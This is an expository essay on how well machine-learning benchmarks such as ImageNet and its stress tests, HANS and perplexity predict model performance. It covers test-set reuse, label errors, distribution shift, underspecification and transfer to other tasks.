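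The Kaggle results are the cleanest evidence that heavy reuse of a test set need not inflate scores much, and they cover many kinds of data and method. But Kaggle entrants have an unusual incentive to avoid overfitting to the public scores, because they know that hidden data will decide the prizes. A researcher who tunes on ImageNet's public validation set can report the result in a paper without a final test on hidden data.

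### New labels for the old images

A test set rebuilt with the original procedure also repeats its flaws. ImageNet gives each picture one label, but *The Benchmarking Epistemology* cites an estimate that about 20% of the pictures have several plausible ones. A model can gain accuracy on such pictures by learning which of the plausible labels ImageNet's labellers tended to choose. Much the same habit would also raise its accuracy on ImageNetV2, which followed ImageNet's procedure.

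*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) collected new labels for the original validation images, allowing more than one per picture, and rescored existing models. Among the lower-scoring half of the models, the old and new scores rose together along a line with a slope of 0.86. The relationship was weaker among the better models. The paper also graded the original ImageNet labels as if they were a model's answers, and several models scored higher than those labels did. One model reached 89.0% on the old labels and 91.2% on the new ones.

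By 2020, the leading models' predictions were often better than the labels used to grade them, so a further gain on the old labels was no longer good evidence of better recognition. "Are We Done with ImageNet?" suggested that the labels might be nearing the end of their usefulness. This is an extremal failure, and neither a fresh sample of pictures with the same kind of label nor a random split like Kaggle's would have revealed it.

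### ImageNot

ImageNetV2 had the same classes and image source as ImageNet, and the models compared were all trained on ImageNet, so the stable ranking might have been specific to ImageNet. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2023) recreated ImageNet's classes from LAION, an enormous collection of captioned web images, using only the captions to select images. The images within each class were much more varied than ImageNet's, and models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on them.

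Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built ImageNot, a dataset meant to differ from ImageNet in nearly everything except size. It has 1,000 classes with 1,000 pictures each, and none of the classes are ImageNet's. A text model chose the pictures by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions, and no human checked the labels. A network trained to tell the two datasets' pictures apart was right 97% of the time.

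Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known network architectures, from AlexNet to recent ones such as ConvNeXt, on ImageNot from scratch. They already knew the ImageNet ranking, so they could have kept adjusting each model until its rank matched. To prevent this, they set the same tuning budget for every model in advance and widened the search for good settings only if a model failed to train at all.

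All nine architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from about 40% for AlexNet to about 60% for EfficientNet V2, compared with 57% and 85% on ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt divided each model's accuracy by AlexNet's to get its relative improvement. These ratios were almost the same on both datasets, with a correlation of 0.99 and a slope of 1.01.

A dataset with many wrong labels can still rank models correctly if the errors are random. With 1,000 classes and a fraction p of the test labels wrong, a model with true accuracy a will score about (1 − p)·a. If 30% of the labels are wrong, models with true accuracies of 80% and 70% score about 56% and 49%. Both scores are far too low, but their order and ratio are unchanged. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports theoretical work that reaches a similar conclusion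 about noisy labels and reliable benchmarking. This reasoning about random errors does not cover consistent labelling habits that a model can learn, which were the problem with ImageNet's own labels.

ImageNot is strong evidence that the main advances of the ImageNet years were not specific to one dataset. But Salaudeen and Hardt tested only nine designs, which they chose for their popularity and influence. A design that did well on ImageNet but poorly elsewhere would probably not have become popular, so the sample may leave out designs that would have ranked differently on the two datasets. The nine also span a wide range of quality. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained them on the much smaller CIFAR-10, the order held on average, but the error bars of many of the best models overlapped.

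### Rankings and scores

In the essay that introduces his book, Hardt concludes from these experiments that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models, not their scores. On this view, critics who cite the drop in scores on ImageNetV2 are faulting benchmarks for failing to predict accuracy on new data, which they were never good at. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because researchers ignored statisticians' advice about test sets and the field progressed anyway.

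The evidence supports him for image classification in the 2010s. A researcher who chose the top ImageNet architecture and retrained it on other data was usually making a good choice, even if the ImageNet score was inaccurate. If ImageNet had suffered badly from Goodhart's law, years of competition would have made the ranking unreliable. The new labels suggest that this was beginning to happen only at the very top of the ranking.

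Hardt does not extend this defence to current language models. Their developers train them on huge amounts of web text that outsiders cannot inspect, so a worse model may rank higher because it has seen more material like the test. Language benchmarks also often combine many tasks into one ranking, and he notes that adding weak models to the comparison can change the order at the top. Other researchers have since rebuilt mathematics tests for language models to look for inflated scores. Quanta Magazine's interview with Hardt, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), describes him as believing that AI benchmarks are "fundamentally broken" but fixable.

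A stable ranking is also of limited help to someone deciding whether to use a model at all. Suppose a company wants to sort photographs automatically and needs at least 80% of them to be labelled correctly. PNASNet qualifies on the original ImageNet images, with 82.9%, but not on ImageNetV2, where it gets 72.2% and is still among the top three models. The best CIFAR-10 model kept first place on the new images while its error rate rose from 1.6% to 4.5%, so a user would have seen nearly three times as many mistakes as expected. Salaudeen and Hardt similarly warn against assuming that their result applies to benchmarks as measures of what a model can do. That use requires the score itself to be right, and the score moved by 14 points when Recht and colleagues changed only how they picked correctly labelled photographs from a single pool.

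## Stress tests under changed conditions

A stress test deliberately changes the conditions to find where a model's performance breaks down, whereas ImageNetV2 was meant to differ from ImageNet only in its pictures. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers used stress tests to find failures that ordinary scores had not shown. Models with almost equal ordinary scores could perform very differently under stress, and remedies that helped on one stress test often did little on another.

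### Shortcut learning

Many of these failures come from shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue, such as the grass behind a cow, that works on the test set but fails elsewhere. To expose a shortcut, a tester has to build examples in which relying on the cue gives the wrong answer.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether image classifiers rely on shape or texture. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People and networks then assigned each image to one of 16 categories. When their answer matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, chose it 22.1% of the time. The networks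 had classified all the original objects and textures correctly, so they could recognise both.

Both "cat" and "elephant" are reasonable labels for a cat with elephant skin, but the result shows that the networks and the people used different cues. Texture is a very good cue on ImageNet. A network that could combine evidence only from patches of 9 by 9 pixels still reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. The small-patch network reached only 10.0% when trained and tested on the repainted pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on them chose shape 81% of the time when shape and texture conflicted. The ResNet-50 could therefore learn shapes, but the original ImageNet could be learned largely without them.

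McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for shortcuts in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. They suspected that models assumed a sentence implies any sentence made up only of its words. In MNLI, a standard dataset for the task, 2,158 training examples fit this rule and 261 contradict it. They also considered two narrower rules, that a sentence implies any unbroken run of its words and that it implies any complete grammatical unit within it.

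Their test, HANS, contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The rules give the right answer for only half of them. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctors", though the words are the same. BERT, a leading language model at the time, was about 84% accurate on MNLI. On the HANS pairs where the rules fail, BERT and three older models mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap the subject and object. All four models were nearly perfect on most of the pairs where the rules work.

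The sentences were also somewhat hard for people. Crowd workers were right on 76% of a sample and three linguists on 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well on both halves, so difficulty alone does not explain why the models failed almost entirely on one half. This pattern of errors is strong evidence that the models used something like the suspected rules.

### How the main vision stress tests work

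Four stress tests based on ImageNet's classes became standard for image classifiers.

| Test | What changes | Size |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Software adds noise, blur, weather effects or digital distortion | 75 altered versions of the validation set |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs on which ResNet-50 networks failed | 7,500 images in 200 classes |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, embroidery, toys and other renditions | 30,000 images in 200 classes |
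| ObjectNet | Photographs of objects in unusual poses, from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds | 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of them shared with ImageNet |

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C from 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. Some corruptions are much harder than others, so they divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner. For corruption type c, the corruption error is

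CE(c) = 100 × Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

where E(s, c) is the share of images the model gets wrong at severity s, and the sums run over the five severities. The final score is the average over the 15 types, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50 scored 76.7.

On clean images, ResNet-50 made 55% as many errors as AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%), but much of this advantage disappeared when the images were corrupted. Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how much each model's errors increased from clean to corrupted images. By that measure, robustness had hardly changed from AlexNet to ResNet.

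Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A, described in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, by downloading large numbers of photographs and discarding those that ResNet-50 networks classified correctly. They started with 81,413 dragonfly pictures, for example, and the filter left 8,925. After a further step to vary the types of mistake, they picked 80 by hand. DenseNet-121, which was not used for filtering, scored about 2% on ImageNet-A, while the team estimated human accuracy at about 90%. Different networks evidently share many weaknesses. But the 2% does not measure accuracy on unfiltered photographs from the web, since the filter had already removed 89% of the dragonfly pictures.

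The filter also ties the difficulty of ImageNet-A to one kind of network. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among better models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. The paper also reports this pattern in Swag, a language test filtered in a similar way. The best model scored 59% when Swag came out, compared with 85% for a human expert, and BERT reached 86% two months later.

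ObjectNet's designers avoided this dependence by deciding in advance what to vary. Its labels have drawn some criticism, but Taori and colleagues note that accuracy still drops substantially once label problems are taken into account.

### Effective robustness

Newer classifiers usually do better on stress tests, but they also do better on ordinary images. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues ran 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. They distinguished natural shifts, where the photographs are unmodified, from synthetic ones, where software alters existing images. For each natural shift, they fitted a curve to 78 standard models, which used only ImageNet's usual training data and no special technique for robustness. Effective robustness is a model's distance above this curve:

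ρ = accuracy under shift − β(ordinary accuracy)

where β is the accuracy that the curve predicts. The curve is a straight line once each accuracy p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, a rise from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, counts for about as much as a rise from 50% to 67%.

For example, EfficientNet-L2, a Google network also trained on 300 million other images, scored 88.3% on ImageNet. The curve predicted that it would score 79.7% on ImageNetV2, a drop of 8.6 points. It scored 80.8%, a drop of 7.5 points, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points. This was one of the best results in the survey, but the drop was only about an eighth smaller than predicted.

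High effective robustness does not always make a model more useful. The ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on repainted pictures had an effective robustness of 1.4 points on ImageNetV2, but its accuracy on the original images was 60.2%, about 16 points below that of a normal ResNet-50. It was also much less accurate than the normal model on the new images. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change a technique makes to a given model's accuracy under shift.

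The survey's main finding was that ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy under natural shift very well, with an r² of 1.00 on ImageNetV2 and 0.95 on ObjectNet. The survey included 86 models that used techniques meant to improve robustness, but these mostly did little on the natural shifts. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to synthetic corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks, which compute tiny pixel changes to fool a network.

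Some methods did help on particular shifts. DeepAugment, a method that distorts training images by running them through a deliberately damaged network, gave up to 11.2 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R when combined with another such method. DeepAugment gave none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and even that was unreliable. Some networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained about 1.5 points on ImageNetV2, but one trained on 300 million images was slightly below the curve.

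### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same regularity outside ImageNet. They trained more than 3,000 models, including older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests. After a similar rescaling, the models' accuracies on ordinary and shifted test data lay close to a straight line when plotted against each other. R² was 0.995 for the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Changing a model's settings, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but rarely off it.

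They offer a simple model of why this might happen. Suppose the examples in each of two classes form a normally distributed cloud. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α and their spread by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. For a classifier that separates the classes with a flat boundary,

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy falls to 91.9%, and one with 84.1% falls to 75.8%. The random movement hardly matters when the data have many dimensions, because it is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the direction that the classifier uses.

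This argument requires the shift to be independent of the classifier. The line can break if an adversary picks the direction after seeing the models, or if a model's earlier training data contained information about the shift. It can also break if the shift changes the shape of the clouds. Miller and colleagues saw this when they added random noise to CIFAR-10 images. The R² was 0.44 with noise independent from pixel to pixel, but 0.93 with noise that had the same correlations as the images.

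The most worrying exception was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images used to test breast cancer detection. The test under shift used slides from a hospital absent from the training data, with different staining and imaging. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. Their ordinary scores therefore gave no indication of which models would work there.

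Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even make ordinary and shifted accuracy negatively correlated. The linear relationship between the two is strong for many shifts, but a developer has to check that it holds for the shift in question.

### Underspecification

A related problem arises even when two models come from the same training process. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it could return many different models that score equally well on ordinary test data. Those models may have learned different cues, and the process gives no basis for choosing between them.

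They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and other chance elements of training. They also took 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that Google had already trained on 300 million images, and varied only the final stage of training. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy across networks, with the corruptions at their highest severity.

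| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| ImageNet-C, pixelation | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| ImageNet-C, contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

The ResNet-50 scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, far more than chance in the choice of images could produce. The seed therefore affected how well the networks handled pixelated images, and their scores on ordinary images gave no useful indication of which networks would score higher on pixelated ones.

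On ObjectNet the variation in accuracy was much smaller, which fits the straight-line results for natural shifts. But networks with similar accuracy could still classify individual images differently. On average, two ResNet-50 networks disagreed on about 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 16% of ImageNet images.

The effect was more extreme in language models. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. Accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8% on MNLI's development set, but from 0.0% to 66.2% on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object. The 0% in the original HANS experiment was therefore partly an accident of that training run, although no copy came close to the human experts' overall accuracy on HANS.

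D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict built into the data. In one study they cite, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The data contained a conflict because the marks helped to predict the labels, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse. An underspecified training process may be able to produce a model that does well both on the test set and elsewhere, but may return a different one. Developers may therefore be able to improve robustness without losing accuracy on the test set.

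The medical evidence for underspecification is weaker than the ImageNet evidence. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease. The copies differed more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test, but there were only 287 of those images. With ten copies of a skin-condition network, chance could explain most of the variation between skin types, with one possible exception.

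### CLIP and varied training data

In 2021 OpenAI's CLIP achieved a much larger gain in effective robustness. CLIP learned to match images with their captions by training on 400 million such pairs from the web. It can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet models lost 12 points on ImageNetV2, while CLIP lost only 6.

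CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once, so Fang and colleagues tested the possible causes separately:

- **Captions in training.** They recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures, then trained one network on the captions and another on the usual class labels. With the same images, neither had more effective robustness than the other.
- **Prompts.** In over a hundred trials with different phrases, any apparent gain came from lower ordinary accuracy.
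- **The training objective.** CLIP uses a contrastive loss, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes others apart. Networks trained on ImageNet pictures with similar losses showed little or no effective robustness.
- **The amount of data.** Earlier experiments had shown that taking a random part of a training set lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

The remaining possible explanation for CLIP's robustness was the variety of its training images. Fang and colleagues trained a network on about 15 million Flickr pictures without captions, then taught it ImageNet's classes using labels from a simple word search of the captions. Its accuracy was 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under distribution shift. A CLIP model trained on the same collection with full captions got 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness, and both were above the line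 for models trained on ImageNet. Captions mattered mainly because they made it easy to gather varied pictures without hand labelling.

The experiments provide convincing evidence about the effect of captions, since both groups had the same images. Their evidence about CLIP itself is less direct, because OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs were proprietary and Fang and colleagues used much smaller datasets.

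The explanation also changes what effective robustness means. Sketches are unfamiliar to a network trained only on ImageNet photographs, but a training set of web images may contain thousands of them. Taori and colleagues raised this problem about the Instagram models' high scores on ImageNet-R, since nobody outside the company knew how many paintings and drawings the training data contained. A high score can still be useful to someone who needs to classify drawings, but it is weaker evidence that the model will work on kinds of images absent from its training data.

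### Stress tests since 2025

The numbers so far come from models of 2022 or earlier and are a poor guide to how often 2026 models fail. Researchers still use the older test sets. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), for example, includes ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet in its tests of vision-language models, which work with both images and text. Newer stress tests cover more than naming the object in a picture. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) also tests whether these models can outline objects and answer questions about images under difficult natural conditions.

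*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) applies the idea to models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. It varied seven factors, including the camera angle, the robot's starting position, the lighting and the wording of the instruction. Even small changes could sharply reduce performance, and changes to the camera angle and starting position reduced it most. Models trained on more varied data were more robust.

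Changes to the instruction caused the second-smallest drop, an average of 25.3 points. Further experiments indicated that the models relied less on the instruction than expected and may have inferred the task from the scene. A model that ignores its instructions will be robust to rewording them, so the stress test alone could not show whether the relatively small drop reflected a good grasp of language or this shortcut.

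The result can also depend on which change the tester picks. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) examined a classifier trained on a widely used collection of real and fake news. On an ordinary random split, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) was 99.1%. On topics absent from the training data, balanced accuracy fell to 94.8%, and the cut-off it used to separate real from fake news became unusable without adjustment. A test on articles from a different period showed almost no loss, so a tester who tried only that change would have concluded that the classifier was robust.

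### Untested changes and training for the test

Testers can check only the changes they think of. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), a thesis, calls measuring robustness to every possible corruption "an ill-posed problem", because nobody has formally described what "every" would include. Taori and colleagues similarly note that even if a model solved all the natural shifts in their survey, others would remain. They also had not tested how well models work for different demographic groups.

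Goodhart's law also applies to stress tests, because developers can train for them. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on ImageNet-C's corruptions and asked anyone who did to say so clearly. Earlier work had already found that training a network on one type of blur did not prepare it for other types. Taori and colleagues later trained a ResNet-50 on four of the corruptions. Its average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 42.1% to 51.8%, but its ordinary accuracy fell by more than 3 points, and its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was close to zero. The higher corruption score no longer indicated the general robustness that Hendrycks and Dietterich had hoped to measure.

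Training for HANS had more mixed results. When McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI's 392,702, most of their models did very well on HANS. Some of the improvement was general, because BERT also did better on a separate set of sentences with different vocabulary and grammar. They also left certain sentence types out of the added examples and tested BERT on those. BERT got every example wrong for one type, passive sentences that do imply the second sentence, as "The lawyer was advised by the actor" implies "The actor advised the lawyer". The added examples still included many passive sentences with the opposite answer, and BERT had probably learned that a passive sentence never implies the second sentence.

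## Do ImageNet accuracy and perplexity predict performance on other tasks?

A stress test changes the inputs but keeps the task. People also assume that a model with better ImageNet accuracy or perplexity will do better at quite different tasks, such as grading eye disease or answering exam questions. Researchers check this by scoring many models on one of these measures and on the other tasks, then calculating how closely the two sets of scores are related. They usually report the Pearson correlation, r, which is 1 if the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

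A high correlation does not show that raising ImageNet accuracy or lowering perplexity causes better performance on other tasks. Bigger networks with more training may do better at everything, in which case a trick that raised only ImageNet accuracy would not help on other tasks, however high the earlier correlation.

The correlation also depends on how varied the models are. Suppose r is 0.93 across a mixed collection of models, and the scatter around the fitted line is the same everywhere. Among models whose proxy scores have a quarter of that collection's spread, r would be about 0.53. A proxy that easily separates weak models from strong ones can therefore be a poor guide for choosing between two strong models.

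### Transfer to other photographs from the web

In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) compared 16 convolutional networks with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%. They tested each one on 12 other image datasets, covering subjects such as food, birds, cars, textures and scenes, and used it in three ways:

- They froze the ImageNet-trained network and trained only a simple classifier on its features, the numbers it computes just before its final layer.
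- They fine-tuned it, which means they continued to train the whole network on the new dataset.
- They discarded the ImageNet training and trained the same architecture from scratch.

ImageNet accuracy correlated with average accuracy on the new datasets at 0.99 for the frozen networks, 0.96 after fine-tuning and 0.55 for networks trained from scratch. For training from scratch, the correlation was 0.86 on the larger datasets but only 0.29, which is not statistically significant, on the seven with fewer than 10,000 examples. Averaging smooths out differences between datasets, so the correlation for any single dataset is likely to be weaker.

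The 0.99 correlation also depended on how the networks had been trained. Kornblith and colleagues had retrained them all with the same settings. When they used the developers' released versions, the correlation for frozen networks was low and not significant. They traced the difference to four training choices, including label smoothing, which teaches a network to be slightly less than certain of the correct label, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a point, but together they worsened transfer by about as much as the gap between the best and worst networks in the study. Several slightly improved the ImageNet score, so a developer who kept every change that raised it would have made the features worse for other uses without noticing. Fine-tuning removed most of the harm.

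Pretraining on ImageNet hardly helped on two datasets, one of car models and one of aircraft. The best network scored 92.7% on cars when trained from scratch and 93.3% when pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. Yet architectures that did better on ImageNet also did better on both datasets, so the benefits of network design transferred even when the learned features added little. This fits the ImageNot experiment, in which nine architectures kept their ImageNet ranking on a very different dataset.

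### Datasets collected for a practical purpose

All 12 of those datasets came from the web, as ImageNet did. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) chose six datasets collected to solve practical problems. They fine-tuned 19 networks on each, from AlexNet to recent designs with up to 83.4% ImageNet accuracy, and searched widely for the best training settings.

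Across all 19 networks, those with higher ImageNet scores generally performed better on other tasks. The trend was much less certain among networks scoring above 70% on ImageNet, which are the ones a practitioner would consider. The table covers only these networks and gives every task's score on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Gain in task score per 10 ImageNet points |
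|---|---|---|
| Identifying animals in camera-trap pictures | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Identifying proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| Detecting melanoma | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Diagnosing cassava leaf disease | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | 0.05 | 0.0 |

The narrow range of models could explain the low correlations, but it would not by itself flatten the slopes, and four of the six slopes are close to zero. Kornblith and colleagues' networks also covered a narrow range and still showed a strong relationship.

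Another possible explanation is that the networks had already reached the best achievable score. This is probably true of the satellite images, where most networks exceeded 99%, but it is not true of eye disease. On that task, Fang and colleagues gained at least 0.03 on the contest's 0-to-1 agreement score by training on larger images, extra data and more varied distortions. After these changes, ResNet-50 scored 0.896, and the deeper ResNet-152, which is better on ImageNet, scored slightly lower, at 0.890. The contest's winning entry, which combined several networks, reached 0.936.

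Fang and colleagues also checked whether the number of classes was responsible. When they repeated the earlier experiment on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, they found the usual strong correlation. They suspect that the origin of the images matters most, because a large enough model trained on web pictures will eventually cover most datasets made from web pictures. Six datasets are too few to establish this. Visual resemblance to ImageNet does not reliably predict the trend, since microscope images look nothing like ImageNet but had the steepest slope, while ordinary photographs of leaves had almost none. The trend also depends on the measure used. For melanoma, it was stronger with plain accuracy than with the contest's own measure, which is suited to a dataset where only 8.8% of the pictures are positive.

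ImageNet accuracy can still help to shortlist models. *LOVM* (Zohar, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested 35 vision-language models on 23 datasets without any further training. On average, the five models with the best ImageNet scores included 45% of the five most accurate models for a given dataset, compared with about 14% for five models picked at random. The order within the five was much less informative, with a rank correlation of 0.18.

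### Perceptual similarity

Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy can also perform worse on another task. Developers of image-generating software often use a classifier's features to judge whether two pictures look alike. Early ImageNet networks were surprisingly good at this, and the more accurate ones seemed to be better at it. In *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022) asked whether this trend had continued.

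The test data were people's judgments of which of two distorted versions of a small image patch looked closer to the original. For a network, the closer version is the one whose features are closer to the original's. The network's Perceptual Score is its percentage agreement with the human judgments. Guessing scores 50 and an untrained network scores 64.3. The highest score one could expect is 73.9, because people disagree with one another.

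Kumar and colleagues trained 722 networks on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, which lowers accuracy considerably. The networks' Perceptual Scores rose with ImageNet accuracy at first, peaked among networks with 20% to 40% accuracy, and then fell. ResNet-18, with 52.0% accuracy, had a Perceptual Score of 68.5, while EfficientNet-B5, with 66.3% accuracy, had a score of 67.2. Past the peak, the correlation between accuracy and Perceptual Score was −0.84 across networks with standard training settings. A three-layer network and a 200-layer one had similar Perceptual Scores, although their ImageNet accuracies were 45 points apart.

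The same thing happened within a single training run. The 200-layer network reached 69.5 in the first few passes through the data, then fell to 67.6 by the end, while its ImageNet accuracy kept improving. Kumar and colleagues tested several possible causes, including how they compared features, the networks' sensitivity to distortion and the large number of ImageNet classes. None fully explained the pattern. Using fewer classes narrowed the gap between a shallow network and a deep one but did not close it.

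This is an extremal failure. The positive relationship held only among networks with low ImageNet accuracy, and modern classifiers score well above that range.

### What perplexity measures

For a text of N tokens, a language model's perplexity is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/16. Their losses, −ln p, are 0.69, 0.69, 1.39 and 2.77, with an average of 1.39, and the exponential of that is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens each time.

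Perplexity became the standard target partly because it is so easy to obtain. Any text will do, and nobody has to write questions or mark answers. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, explain that developers use the loss to monitor training and compare models because it usually tracks performance on other tasks, which is hard to measure comprehensively. (Perplexity is only the loss in another form, so a ranking by one is a ranking by the other.)

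The loss is also unusually predictable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most common formula for it:

loss = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

Here p is the number of parameters, d is the amount of training data, and the other symbols are constants that researchers fit to small models. ε is the loss that would remain however large p and d became. A developer can use such a scaling law to estimate the loss of an expensive model before training it, although this takes care. With models of 4 million to 34 million parameters, researchers could not see the law when they tried only 4 training configurations at each size, but it was accurate when they tried 256.

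### What the average leaves out

Perplexity gives every token the same weight, and most tokens are routine. Consider a text of 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and suppose that only 10 of the tokens depend on knowing a fact or doing a calculation. If a model raises the probability it assigns to each of those 10 from 1% to 90%, its perplexity falls from 7.39 to 7.06. Another model could reach a slightly lower perplexity, 7.03, by cutting the loss on each of the other 990 tokens by 0.05, without improving on those 10 at all.

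For the same reason, failures over long texts may barely raise perplexity. If one token in 1,000 can be predicted only from something many pages earlier, a model that assigns that token a probability of 1% instead of 90% has a perplexity only about 0.45% higher. But a user who asks about the earlier passage will get the wrong answer nearly every time. Tests on short passages can't detect this problem at all.

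The number also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. In the four-token example, the model gave the whole text a probability of 1/256. If another tokenizer cut the same text into eight tokens and the model gave it the same total probability, the perplexity would be 2 instead of 4. The model would be no better at predicting the text. Researchers who compare models with different tokenizers therefore often use bits per character:

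BPC = −log₂ p(text) / number of characters

If the text is 20 characters long, this is 8/20, or 0.4, in both cases. But no such correction removes the dependence on the choice of text. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama. On a test of answering questions in conversation, RedPajama seemed the better training set when models with the same perplexity on C4 were compared, but C4 seemed better when the models had the same perplexity on computer code.

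### Equal loss and unequal performance

Perplexity also does not show how a model will respond to later training. Language models are usually pretrained to predict large amounts of text, then trained further for particular uses. Liu and colleagues tested whether pretrained models with the same loss are equally good starting points. They used artificial text with known rules so that they could calculate the lowest possible loss, and trained models to fill in missing words until their loss was very close to that minimum. They then froze each model and trained a simple classifier on its features to recover the hidden grammar of a sentence.

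| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to harm transfer | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table of the exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table had the lowest possible loss because it contained the right prediction for every gap, but it had the worst features because it had no useful representation of why those predictions were right. Larger models also did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss, by 2.0 to 6.9 points depending on the kind of text. Accuracy kept rising during training after the loss had levelled off.

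Liu and colleagues found that the better models were in flatter regions, where small changes to the weights (the numbers a network adjusts in training) raise the loss only a little. They proved that ordinary training tends to move towards such regions once the loss is as low as it can go. Real models are far from that point because their training text is far too complex. The experiment therefore shows that models with equal loss can differ in ability, but it doesn't show how often this matters in practice.

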